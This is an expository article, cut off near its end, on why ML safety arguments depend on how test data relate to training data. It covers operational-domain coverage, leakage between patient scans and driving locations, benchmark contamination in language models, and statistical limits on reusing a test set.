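# Separating training and test data in the safety testing of machine-learning systems, and why test data miss failures nobody anticipated

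## What a test set is asked to show in a safety argument

A test set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training and then use to evaluate the finished model. No programmer wrote the rules by which such a model finds pedestrians in a car's camera images or marks suspected tumours on scans, so an engineer cannot check those rules by reading the code, as one might with conventional software. Developers therefore rely heavily on test results when they claim that such a system is safe. How well the results support that claim depends on what the test data have in common with the training data, and on how well the test data match the world in which the system will run.

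### Training, tuning and testing

Supervised learning starts from examples paired with labels, which are the answers recorded as correct. For a pedestrian detector, each example is a camera image and its label is a set of boxes, one around each person. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. During training, the model computes an output for an example, a loss function measures how far that output is from the label, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This repeats over all the training data, usually many times. The procedure reduces the loss on one particular collection of images and uses no general description of a pedestrian.

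A low error on the training data is weak evidence that a system will work on new data. A program that stored every training image with its label would score perfectly on those images but could not label a new one. Large neural networks can come close to this. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) cites earlier work in which such networks easily fitted training data with random labels, which they had to memorise because there was no rule to learn. Developers test on held-out data, where memorised labels do not help, to check whether a system has learned a rule or memorised its examples.

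One held-out set is not quite enough, because training leaves many choices open. Someone has to decide how large the network should be, how big a step the algorithm takes at each adjustment and when to stop. Developers settle these by training several versions and comparing them on a further set, the tuning data. The winner's score on the tuning data flatters it, since the developers picked it for scoring well there. Test data, kept out of both steps, give the final figure. (If people other than the developers hold the test data, and use them only once someone proposes a model for release, they are verification data, a stricter arrangement.)

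In practice, the three sets usually come from dividing one pool. A 2026 review of systems that read brain scans, *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of traumatic brain injury based on brain CT scans*, found that splits of 80/20 and 60/20/20 were common and that few studies also tested on scans from elsewhere. Some developers skip the separation. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, found that 68 of 201 papers on medical-imaging models, about a third, did not test on a held-out set.

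### Two meanings of "validation"

Kim and colleagues mainly examined how papers use the word "validation". Machine-learning researchers have long called the tuning data the "validation set", whereas in medicine and ordinary speech, validating something means confirming that it works. Of the 201 papers, 118 used "validation" for tuning, 74 for testing and 9 for both. One paper they quote divided its cases into 400 for training, 45 for "validation" and 95 for an independent test. Another chose its best model on a "tuning set" and measured that model on a "validation set". A reader told only a model's accuracy "in validation" can't tell whether the figure comes from data that helped to select the model, and Kim and colleagues warn that the confusion may make these systems seem to perform better than they do.

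In regulation, "validation" has a legal meaning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, defines it in the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) as objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. FDA asks manufacturers not to use the word for training or tuning in their submissions. It also counts what developers often call "internal testing" as part of development, and reserves "test data" for the data used to produce the validation evidence. The definition comes from a part of the device regulations that FDA has since mostly replaced by reference to an international quality standard, under a rule effective 2 February 2026. MedTech Dive reported that FDA's device chief spoke in April 2026 of plans to finalise the guidance, which was still a draft at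 that time.

In its April 2026 draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) repeats its earlier advice that anyone who uses "validation" to mean tuning should say so. The terms "tuning data" and "test data" avoid the ambiguity.

The disagreement over the word matters because the two activities support different claims. Tuning shows that one version of a model performs better than another on some data. Saying that a device is fit for use means that it works when particular people use it in a particular place. IMDRF therefore separates testing the model on independent data from clinical evaluation, which covers the whole device together with its users and their workflow. A good test result is one piece of evidence that the device is fit for use.

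### Where the test result sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers must specify that environment as an operational domain, the set of conditions in which they intend the system to work. For a shuttle bus, this might be city streets below 40 km/h, by day, without snow. Safety requirements specify what the system must do within that domain, precisely enough for a measurement to show when it falls short. For example, "Miss no more than 2 in every 1,000 pedestrians within 50 metres" is specific enough to test, while "Detect pedestrians reliably" is too vague.

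The safety argument then uses the test result in two steps. The first is that the model missed fewer than 2 in 1,000 pedestrians in the test set, which the test measures directly. The second is that the test set represents the operational domain, so the model will also miss fewer than 2 in 1,000 on the street. This second step is a claim about the data, and no score on the test set can support it. It needs separate evidence about where the images came from and what they contain.

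Whether an error rate is acceptable is a separate judgement. The factors IMDRF lists for medical devices are how serious the condition is, whether a later check in the workflow can catch an error, and how far the device acts without a clinician. A miss rate that is acceptable in a tool whose output a radiologist reviews may be unacceptable in one that triggers treatment by itself.

The hardest problem for a safety case is unanticipated failures, meaning failures in a condition that nobody named when the data and tests were specified. The condition can be a common one. People in wheelchairs are an everyday sight on city streets, but when a detector misses one, the failure is unanticipated if nobody on the project thought of wheelchairs. The FDA similarly describes bias in AI devices as a tendency to err in a way that is systematic but sometimes unforeseeable, in all or part of the intended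 population.

### Training data as requirements

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, explained why learned software fits badly into the usual way of arguing for safety. Car makers follow a development process drawn as a V. Engineers write requirements, then designs, then code down the left side, and test each level against the corresponding document up the right side. This process depends on having those documents. A tester can turn a written requirement such as "detect persons using wheelchairs" into a test, and a reviewer can ask why if that requirement is missing.

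In inductive learning, an algorithm derives a general rule from examples, so there is no written requirement to test against. Koopman and Wagner argue that the training set takes the place of the requirements, because the examples in effect tell the system what to do, and that held-out data take the place of the check. If the training images for a pedestrian detector show few or no wheelchair users, the system has no effective requirement to detect them. Nobody decided to leave that requirement out, and a reviewer is unlikely to notice, because it is much harder to spot what is missing from a million images than from a written document.

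According to Koopman and Wagner, the check works only if the held-out data differ from the training data in everything except the features the model ought to learn. Suppose, as an invented example, that every pedestrian in the training images stands on a light-coloured pavement. A model might learn to respond to pale ground below an upright shape. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the collected data but not in operation, is called a shortcut. If the held-out images show the same pavements, a model that relies on the shortcut would still score perfectly. Held-out images from a town with dark asphalt would expose the problem. A random split of one pool cannot meet the condition, because it gives both portions the same pavements in the same proportions.

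Kuwajima and colleagues, all at the car-parts maker DENSO, instead treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design. Developers and their clients would first agree on the conditions in which the system must work and how often each occurs. They would then collect test data to match, and only after that assemble whatever training data achieve a good result. Kuwajima and colleagues object to the current practice of dividing one pool of data in two, because the halves resemble each other but their relation to the conditions the system will meet in operation is unknown or merely assumed.

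The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Koopman and Wagner's mapping better describes what happens when a team gathers data and trains on them, while Kuwajima and colleagues describe what a careful team would do instead. Their scheme has the advantage that an outsider can read the written list of conditions and find fault with it. But it helps with wheelchair users only if somebody puts them on the list.

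### The weighted sum

A short formula gives the size of the error. Divide everything that the system meets in operation into conditions that do not overlap. Write p(c) for the share of condition c in operation and f(c) for the model's failure rate in that condition. Then

**operational failure rate = Σ p(c) × f(c)**

where Σ means "add up over all conditions". A test estimates a sum of the same form, but with the test set's own shares, q(c):

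**expected test result = Σ q(c) × f(c)**

The two agree if the test data are a representative sample, meaning each condition appears as often as it does in operation. If q(c) is zero, the term for condition c drops out, and f(c) could be anything up to 100% without changing the result.

In an invented example, wheelchair users are 0.5% of the people the car meets. The pedestrian detector misses 40% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. The test set contains no wheelchair users.

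| | Share in operation | Share in test set | Missed | Adds to true rate | Adds to test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 0.5% | 0% | 40% | 0.20% | 0 |
| Everyone else | 99.5% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0995% | 0.10% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | about 0.30% | 0.10% |

The detector's true miss rate is three times the measured one. It meets the requirement of at most 2 misses in 1,000 on the test set but exceeds that limit on the street, where two thirds of the people it misses are wheelchair users.

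More data from the same source do not help. With 10,000 people in the test set, the usual 95% margin of error puts the rate between roughly 0.04% and 0.16%. With a million people, the range narrows to between 0.094% and 0.106%. The larger test estimates the wrong quantity more precisely, and it looks more convincing in a safety case.

A random sample can also miss a condition by chance, but collecting more data then fixes the problem, because the source can supply the condition. A test set of 200 people drawn at random from operation would contain one wheelchair user on average, and none about 37% of the time. A set of 10,000 people drawn the same way would include about 50 wheelchair users, and the detector would miss about 20 of them.

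Leaving a condition out of the test set has little effect on the measured error rate if the model performs about as well in that condition as in the others. Kuwajima and colleagues give an illustrative specification in which 60% of driving is by day and 40% by night, and in which the model may mistake 10% of pedestrians for vehicles by day and 15% by night. If pedestrians are spread over day and night in those same proportions, the permitted overall rate is 12%. A test set filmed only by day would give 10%, a modest underestimate. The wheelchair case is worse because the source that left wheelchair users out of the test data also left them out of the training data, which is why the detector misses them so often. The model therefore tends to perform worst on the cases the test set omits.

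Even a correct overall miss rate can hide the problem. If the test set had included wheelchair users at their true share of 0.5%, the result would have been 0.30%, and a project with a looser limit, say 5 misses in 1,000, would have accepted a detector that misses two in five wheelchair users. Only a separate figure for that slice reveals the 40% miss rate, where a slice is a subset of the data with some property in common. Kuwajima and colleagues want a required performance for each condition partly for this reason, and they hold that worst-case performance matters more than the average in a safety-critical system. But their illustrative table divides the data only by weather and time of day, so wheelchair users would be spread across all four cells and no cell would show their miss rate separately.

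### What training and test data can share

Test data kept separate from the training data may still share three things with them, and each makes a different part of the calculation unreliable.

The training and test sets may share examples. If images of the same pedestrian, filmed a second apart, appear in both sets, the model can do well on the test image from memory, and the measured f(c) will be too low. This is a form of leakage, which occurs when information about the test data reaches the model through its training.

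Training and test data may share a source, such as one city, one hospital or one make of camera. This matters even if no image appears in both sets, because the source determines the shares q(c) and sets some of them to zero.

The training and test sets may also share human assumptions that determine what counts as a failure. If the instructions to the people drawing the boxes define a pedestrian as a person on foot, a wheelchair user gets no box in either set. The scoring software then records a correct answer when the detector misses her and a false alarm when it finds her. Adding wheelchair users to such a test set in their true proportion would therefore leave the measured miss rate at 0.10%.

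## Leakage between training and test data

Leakage gives a model information about the test data that it will not have in operation, so its test results look better than they should.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types. Four arise when researchers fail to separate the data: they use no test set, preprocess training and test data together, choose input features using both, or leave duplicates across the two. In the fifth, the model uses input features it should not have, such as a stand-in for the answer. In the other three, the test set does not fit the claim researchers make from it, because it contains data from before the training period, depends on the training data (such as when the same patients appear in both), or samples the wrong population. Earlier writers did not count this last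 type as leakage.

Their survey collected 22 papers from 17 fields that had reported such errors, affecting 294 papers. The total had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024, when Kapoor and Narayanan last updated Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. In law, for example, reviewers found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The counts cannot be used to estimate the share of all machine-learning papers with leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that reported errors. They treat the total as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

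### How the information gets across

Leakage is most direct when the same example, such as a scan, appears in both the training and test data. Duplicates often enter when people merge public collections and upload the result under a new name, so that one scan arrives twice, perhaps resized or recompressed. Developers may also create duplicates by copying examples of a rare disease to balance a data set, or by adding flipped and rotated versions of each image to enlarge it. If they do this before splitting the data, versions of the same original can end up in both the training and test sets.

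Separate records can carry the same information. Two neighbouring slices of a brain scan are different images, but they show the same skull and tumour, recorded by the same machine on the same day. A model that recognises the patient can repeat the label it learned for that patient in training. Repeated drives down one street and related molecules cause the same problem. In *Refnd* (2026), two models' predictions for peptides (short protein chains) had correlations of 0.60 and 0.66 with the true values under a random split. Both correlations fell to about 0.51 when the split kept similar sequences together.

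When a system predicts future events, splitting its data at random can let it train on information from after the dates it is tested on. Suppose a team wants to predict pump failures and randomly splits its sensor logs from 2020 to 2024. The training data then include days in 2024 when pumps from one batch broke down, and the model can use that information when tested on a day in 2021, when nobody could have had it.

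Preprocessing can leak information from the test data into training even when no record appears in both sets. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used blood samples from 59 people, 40 of them with Parkinson's disease, and 22,277 measurements of gene activity per person. Over 200 of these measurements would differ between patients and healthy people at the 1% significance level by chance alone. If a researcher picks the measurements that differ most across all 59 people, the selection includes chance differences that also hold in the test people. Selecting measurements this way raised the model's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, which is 0.5 for guessing) from 0.711 to 0.998. Choosing measurements by how much they vary, without looking at the diagnosis, had no such effect.

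Some input features reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle* mentions published models that predicted sepsis from an antibiotic prescription, and death from a hospital chaplain's blessing. The doctor suspected sepsis before writing the prescription, so the model's warning comes too late to help. Keeping all of a patient's records in either the training set or the test set doesn't expose this error, because the test records include the prescription too. Someone who knows the ward has to check when each piece of information becomes available.

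### What a random split does to 5,000 slices

Suppose 100 patients each contribute 50 slices from one scan. A developer shuffles the 5,000 slices and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. Each patient then has about 40 slices in training and 10 in testing. The probability that all 50 of a patient's slices fall in the test set is about 0.2⁵⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁵, so in practice the training data include every test patient. For a test slice in the middle of a scan, the chance that at least one of the two adjacent slices is also in the training data is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%.

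Splitting by patient instead, with 80 patients for training and 20 for testing, gives the same 4,000 and 1,000 slices. A reader who knows only the slice counts can't tell which split the developer used. The split by patient also shows how limited the evidence is, because the 1,000 test slices come from only 20 people, and a model that fails on one person's anatomy will probably fail on many of that person's slices.

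Papers often leave out the information needed to tell whether data leaked between the training and test sets. About 31% of the studies covered by *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* used slices or patches of scans, and few of those that fed them to image networks reported whether they had kept each person's data entirely in one set.

### Leaky splits against clean ones

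Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much leakage changes test accuracy. They trained three image networks on MRI slices to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, once with the data divided by slice and once by person. Each real data set had equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

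| Data | Accuracy, split by slice | Accuracy, split by person |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS, 200 people | 94–99% | 66–69% |
| Alzheimer's, OASIS, 34 people | 99% | 54–57% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI, 200 people | 95–97% | 66–70% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI, 200 people | 94–96% | 47–48% |
| Parkinson's, Versilia, 34 people | 93–98% | 43–54% |
| OASIS, 200 people, random labels | 94–96% | 49–53% |

For the last row, Yagis and colleagues gave each person a random label, so there was no disease to detect. The networks still scored about 95% when slices from the same person were in both the training and test data, which they can only have done by recognising people. The Parkinson's results look similar, since the networks were only guessing when the data were split by person. Cutting the Alzheimer's data from 200 people to 34 lowered the true performance but slightly raised the score with leakage.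 These networks overfitted badly, often reaching 100% on the training data, so the gaps may be larger than a better-trained model would show. Even so, a test that gives 95% on random labels is worthless as evidence.

Leakage inflates a score less when the task is easy. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) compared the two kinds of split on optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image tissue in thin layers. For breast tissue, accuracy was 98% with images split at random and 93% with subjects kept apart. For one set of retinal images, the figures were 90% and 60%. Tampu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how hard each task is, since a model that can already find cancer gains little from having seen the same patients in training. This is a problem for safety testing because leakage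 tends to inflate scores most on the tasks the model does worst.

Tampu and colleagues also examined a public retinal data set that users had downloaded more than 14,500 times. In one version, its compilers had supplied a split in which training and test data overlapped by 92%. The same network scored 91% on that split and 67% when Tampu and colleagues split the data by patient. Researchers had used the supplied split in several published studies without noticing the overlap.

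The gap is smaller for brain tumours, which are easier to see than early Parkinson's disease. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) took 3,064 slices from 233 patients, confirmed that no two images were identical, and trained four networks under each kind of split. Splitting by image rather than by patient raised balanced accuracy (the average over the three tumour types) by 3 to 5 percentage points. For one network it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, so the error rate fell from 6.1% to 1.8%. The average difference between this network's confidence and its accuracy also shrank, from 3.2 points to 0.3. A hospital that relied on the image split and planned to send only low-confidence cases to a radiologist would therefore trust the confidence scores too much. Li and Oluwadare could not establish how much of the gain came from recognising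 patients and how much from shared anatomy or scanner settings, but neither would be available for a new patient.

When a dataset has many recordings per person, a model's apparent predictive ability can disappear once the data are split by person. Datta and Miranda Soberanis predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 5,875 voice recordings made by 42 people. When they split the data by recording, their model explained about 10% of the variation in severity. When they put all of each person's recordings in either the training data or the test data, it did slightly worse than always predicting the average.

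Driving data can leak when training and test drives cover the same places. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja and colleagues (2023) studied online mapping, in which a car uses its sensors to draw lane dividers, road edges and crossings without a stored map. Researchers mostly train and test these systems on two datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. The compilers had put each drive entirely in either the training or the test data, but the cars kept returning to the same streets. About 85% of the nuScenes test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. When Lilja and colleagues made new splits that kept the locations apart, the best camera-based method fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on a 100-point accuracy scale on nuScenes, and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2, which covers more ground.

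In one picture in their paper, a model trained on the original split correctly drew a side road that was not visible in any of the camera images. The model had apparently matched the images to a location in its training data and reproduced the map of that location.

The leak also misled engineers about how to improve their systems. Training on four times as many frames from the same drives raised the nuScenes score by up to 24.9 points under the original split, but by at most 0.7 when the training and test locations were separate. A team relying on the original figures would have spent its budget on more frames from familiar streets. The ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same, so the benchmark was still somewhat useful for comparing them. But a safety requirement limits the failure rate itself, and a correct ranking does not help a developer show that a system meets that limit.

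### Why deleting leaked test images is not enough

An obvious way to correct for leaked images is to delete them from the test set and score the model again. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, using the most widely used public collection of brain-tumour scans. Of the 1,600 test images, 460 (28.8%) had a near-identical training image. Removing them changed the balanced accuracy of nine networks by less than one percentage point on average, which could suggest that the duplicates did no harm.

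There are good reasons to doubt that. Among the test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient, 95.5% shared that patient with the training data, so most of the images left after the deletion probably did too. The deleted images may also have been harder or easier than the rest for unrelated reasons. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, another study of brain-tumour scans, first put the inflation at under 0.5 points by comparing leaked with clean test images. When the researchers later retrained their models on a clean split, they found 3 to 8 points. They withdrew the first estimate, explaining that the two groups of images came from different sources and that their search had missed duplicates. After retraining, accuracy fell on images whose duplicates or patients had been in the training data and hardly changed on the rest, as expected if leakage was the cause.

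Evidence from another field fits the larger estimate. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines six datasets of malicious programs converted into images for a neural network to classify. Four contained substantial leakage, and accuracy on those fell by 5.3 to 10.5 percentage points after cleaning. The other two showed no measurable loss. Cleaning also shrinks the training data, which could explain part of the drop.

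### Test questions in web-scale training data

Developers train language models on text gathered from much of the public web. Researchers write or collect tests separately rather than setting aside part of this text, and a test's problems and answers may already be in the training data. Researchers usually call this kind of leakage "contamination".

Image models trained on web data have the same problem, and estimates of its size depend on the detector. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that OpenAI found overlaps of up to 21.5% between the training data of its image model CLIP and standard test sets, using a detector it had trained for the purpose. The developers of OpenCLIP, a similar model, used a simpler image fingerprint on different training data and found overlaps of 1% to 5%.

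The usual way to detect leakage in text is to search the training data for every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in a test question. This finds verbatim copies but misses paraphrases, translations and programs with renamed variables. It can also flag a harmless quotation that appears in both texts. Outsiders cannot run this check without access to the training data.

Test authors can also put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file they publish. Developers can then discard any web page that contains the string, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it. The method fails when somebody copies a question to a forum without the marker, or when a developer does not filter. It also does not help with test problems taken from material that was public before the test existed.

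If test questions are written after the training data were collected, the training data cannot contain copies of them. But a new question may closely resemble an old one, and models may score lower on new questions only because those questions are harder. The questions stop being new once they are published and the next model is trained on them. Keeping them private delays this, but developers who repeatedly consult the scores will still adapt their models to the test.

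### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a test of programming ability whose problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a real fault and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 of its problems, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Model developers widely reported scores on it, and OpenAI treats progress in such coding skills as relevant to its safety framework.

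Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, examines why. It reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task was to fix a diagram tool, but its tests tried to load a function named get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond the task described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a repair of three. The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

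The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that o3 often failed, so it is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. About 82 of those 138 were flawed, or 16% of all 500, and the other 362 may contain flaws that nobody looked for. A programmer who solved everything except the 82 would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

Some models nevertheless solved problems that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which was not specified in the description. The model's written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes, that such a parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1.

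OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the problem descriptions, the original human fixes and the tests, and used it to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. A further model judged how much each of the three revealed and, for the strongest cases, whether GPT-5's questions had given away the answer. All three had memorised some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from one fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the fix.

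This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model had seen or how many points that exposure added to its score. This kind of questioning also cannot rule out exposure, because a model that fails to recite a fix may still have seen it and may still benefit.

The two defects made each other worse. When a test accepts only one function name and the task never mentions it, a model has little chance of passing unless it has seen the fix. Improvement on such problems therefore depends more on memory than on programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

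### Preventing and detecting leakage

The main remedy is to split the data by larger units than single records. Developers put all records that share a patient, vehicle or place on the same side of the split. If the system predicts events, they train on data up to a certain date and test on later data. If it will be used in new hospitals or cities, they hold out entire sites for testing. They should search for duplicates before splitting, so that copies stay together, and should fit every preprocessing step to the training data alone.

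Grouping needs reliable identifiers, which public data sets often lack. Vangala and colleagues had to recover patient numbers by matching images to an older release. Even when a release includes patient numbers, they can be uncertain. Li and Oluwadare found 42 patient codes that became 18 when they dropped a trailing letter, and they could not determine whether each of the 18 represented one person.

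A method for finding duplicates should be tested on data known to contain none. Vangala and colleagues tried a common image fingerprint on a set of chest X-rays without duplicates, and it flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates, because X-rays of the same body part in the same pose have similar fingerprints. They then compared images pixel by pixel instead. This method flagged a distinct cluster of near-identical pairs in the brain scans and no such cluster in the X-rays.

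Training a baseline on metadata alone is an easy way to find leaked labels. Vangala and colleagues gave a simple model the dimensions, file size and compression settings of each brain image, but not its content. It distinguished scans with a tumour from scans without one at 95.9% balanced accuracy, about as well as some of the image networks. The collection had merged several sources with different proportions of tumours, so a file's format indicated its likely label. A high score on this collection is therefore poor evidence that a network recognises tumours. The result does not prove that the networks rely on differences between the sources, since they never see file sizes. A low baseline score would not have ruled out leakage, because traces of the source can remain in the pixels.

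Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers also fill in a sheet of 21 questions to explain why their model is free of each type of leakage. The sheet requires researchers to state how they split the data, but readers need access to the data and code to verify the answers.

### Matching the split to the intended use

Strict splits can also mislead by making a system look worse than it is. Wadoux and colleagues raised this objection in 2021 to spatial cross-validation, in which map-makers hold out whole blocks of territory for testing. If a map of forest biomass is based on sample plots scattered evenly over a region, most points on the map lie close to a plot. Holding out large blocks tests predictions far from any training plot, which are rare in the actual map, and so overstates the map's error. If the plots are scattered at random, an ordinary random split gives a fairer estimate. If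 they are clustered around a few roads, a random split is too optimistic, because the test plots lie near the training plots while most of the forest does not.

Test data should be related to the training data in the same way as the data the system will meet in operation. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition reflects this by counting dependence between the training and test sets as leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence. A shuttle bus that will only run on one route may fairly be tested on that route, using drives made after the training drives. A company that wants to send its cars to a new city needs a test on a city absent from the training data. Lilja and colleagues supply splits for new streets in familiar cities and for new cities. The method that scored 55.2 on new Argoverse 2 streets averaged 45.5 in new cities, and which figure applies depends on where the cars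 will operate.

The same distinction applies in medicine. A tool for diagnosing new patients needs training and test data split by patient. A device that follows one person's symptoms over several months may learn from that person's early recordings, as long as its developers test it on later ones. Splitting the recordings at random is wrong in both cases.

When developers are unsure how a system will be used, the stricter split is the safer basis for a safety claim. A pessimistic result can delay a good system, but leakage can lead developers to release a dangerous one. Developers can only separate groups they know about, however, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the dependencies in a data set are often unknown. A hospital might have scanned its most urgent cases on one machine, and a developer who splits the data by patient would leave images from that machine in both the training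 and test data.

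## Reusing a test set while improving the model

A test set that shares no examples, patients or streets with the training data can still lose its value through reuse. Suppose a team scores a pedestrian detector on its test images, changes the network, scores it again, and keeps the change if the score has risen. This is adaptive reuse, which means using results on a test set to decide what to change and then scoring the changed model on the same set. The score may have risen because the detector is better, or because it happens to suit these images. The team cannot tell which, so it keeps some lucky changes along with the good ones, and the lucky gains add up over many rounds. No test image enters the training data, but information about the test images reaches the model through the team's decisions, so the test set has in effect become tuning data.

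### How reuse widens the margin of error

Take a test set of n examples drawn at random from operation, and one model that the team fixed before looking at any of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits the chance that the measured error rate is wrong by more than ε:

**chance of a gap larger than ε ≤ 2 × exp(−2ε²n)**

With n = 10,000, this limit is 5% for a gap of 1.4 percentage points. The inequality holds for every error rate, so the limit is higher than necessary when the miss rate is very low.

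If a team fixes k models in advance and tests them all on the same n examples, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from this bound, which adds up the limits for the individual models. With 10,000 test examples, the margin that covers every model at 95% confidence is 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. Testing many more models therefore widens the margin only slightly, provided the team completed its list before it saw the first score.

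Adaptive choice breaks that condition because each model the team tests depends on earlier scores. The calculation then has to cover every model the team might have reached. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) counts these models. A test of n examples has n + 1 possible scores, so a team that follows a fixed rule has one possible first model, n + 1 possible second models, and (n + 1)^(k−1) possible models at round k. For 1,000 rounds on 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's bound with this count gives a margin of 68 percentage points. A measured error of 5% would be compatible with a true error of 73%, so the guarantee is nearly useless. Ignoring constants and factors of log n, the worst-case error of the estimate grows as √(k/n), compared with √(log k/n) for fixed models.

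Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that shows a test score can drift at the faster rate. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were decided by coin toss. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these lists matches the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages. By a normal approximation, the vote scores about 57%. On new questions it would score 50%, because the contestant has learned nothing about the task.

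### Two algorithms that ration test results

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout. An algorithm called Thresholdout stands between the developers and the test data:

1. A developer submits a model, and the algorithm computes its average error on the training data and on the test data.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 point, the algorithm returns the training figure.
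3. If they differ by more, it returns the test figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. Its design comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one record. Because no answer depends strongly on any one test example, developers learn too little to fit a model to the test set.

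Dwork and colleagues tried this on artificial data with random labels, using 10,000 training records, 10,000 test records and 10,000 features. Their simulated developer kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The model's true accuracy was 50%, but its measured accuracy on the ordinary test set was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true value.

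The settings in that simulation were looser than the proof requires. The theorem requires about 7 million test examples to answer 1,000 queries to within 5 points at 95% confidence with a budget of one. Neural networks also often make almost no errors on their training data, so the two averages would differ by more than the threshold nearly every time, and the budget would soon run out. The proof allows the training average to be replaced by a figure from another source, so developers could use a separate tuning set instead.

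Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where contestants mainly need to know whether they have beaten their previous best:

1. The organiser computes the new model's error on the hidden labels.
2. If the error is lower than the best published so far by more than a fixed step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that step.
3. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best figure.

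With a step of 5 points, the published figure can improve at most about 20 times, however many models a contestant submits. This sharply limits how many different models the feedback could have led the contestant to submit. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, the guaranteed margin is about 16 points, which is far better than 68 but still wide. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step from the data. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real competition and got almost the same ranking as the organisers. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result is mainly evidence that the Ladder does no harm.

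The protection weakens when one contestant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. Thresholdout and the Ladder also don't show developers which examples their model got wrong, and an engineer trying to make a detector safer will want to look at those examples.

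### Benchmarks that withstood heavy reuse

Machine-learning researchers have reused some test sets for years without these defences, and the damage appears much smaller than the worst case. The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that the field had competed on for almost ten years. They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and tested a decade's worth of models on the new sets.

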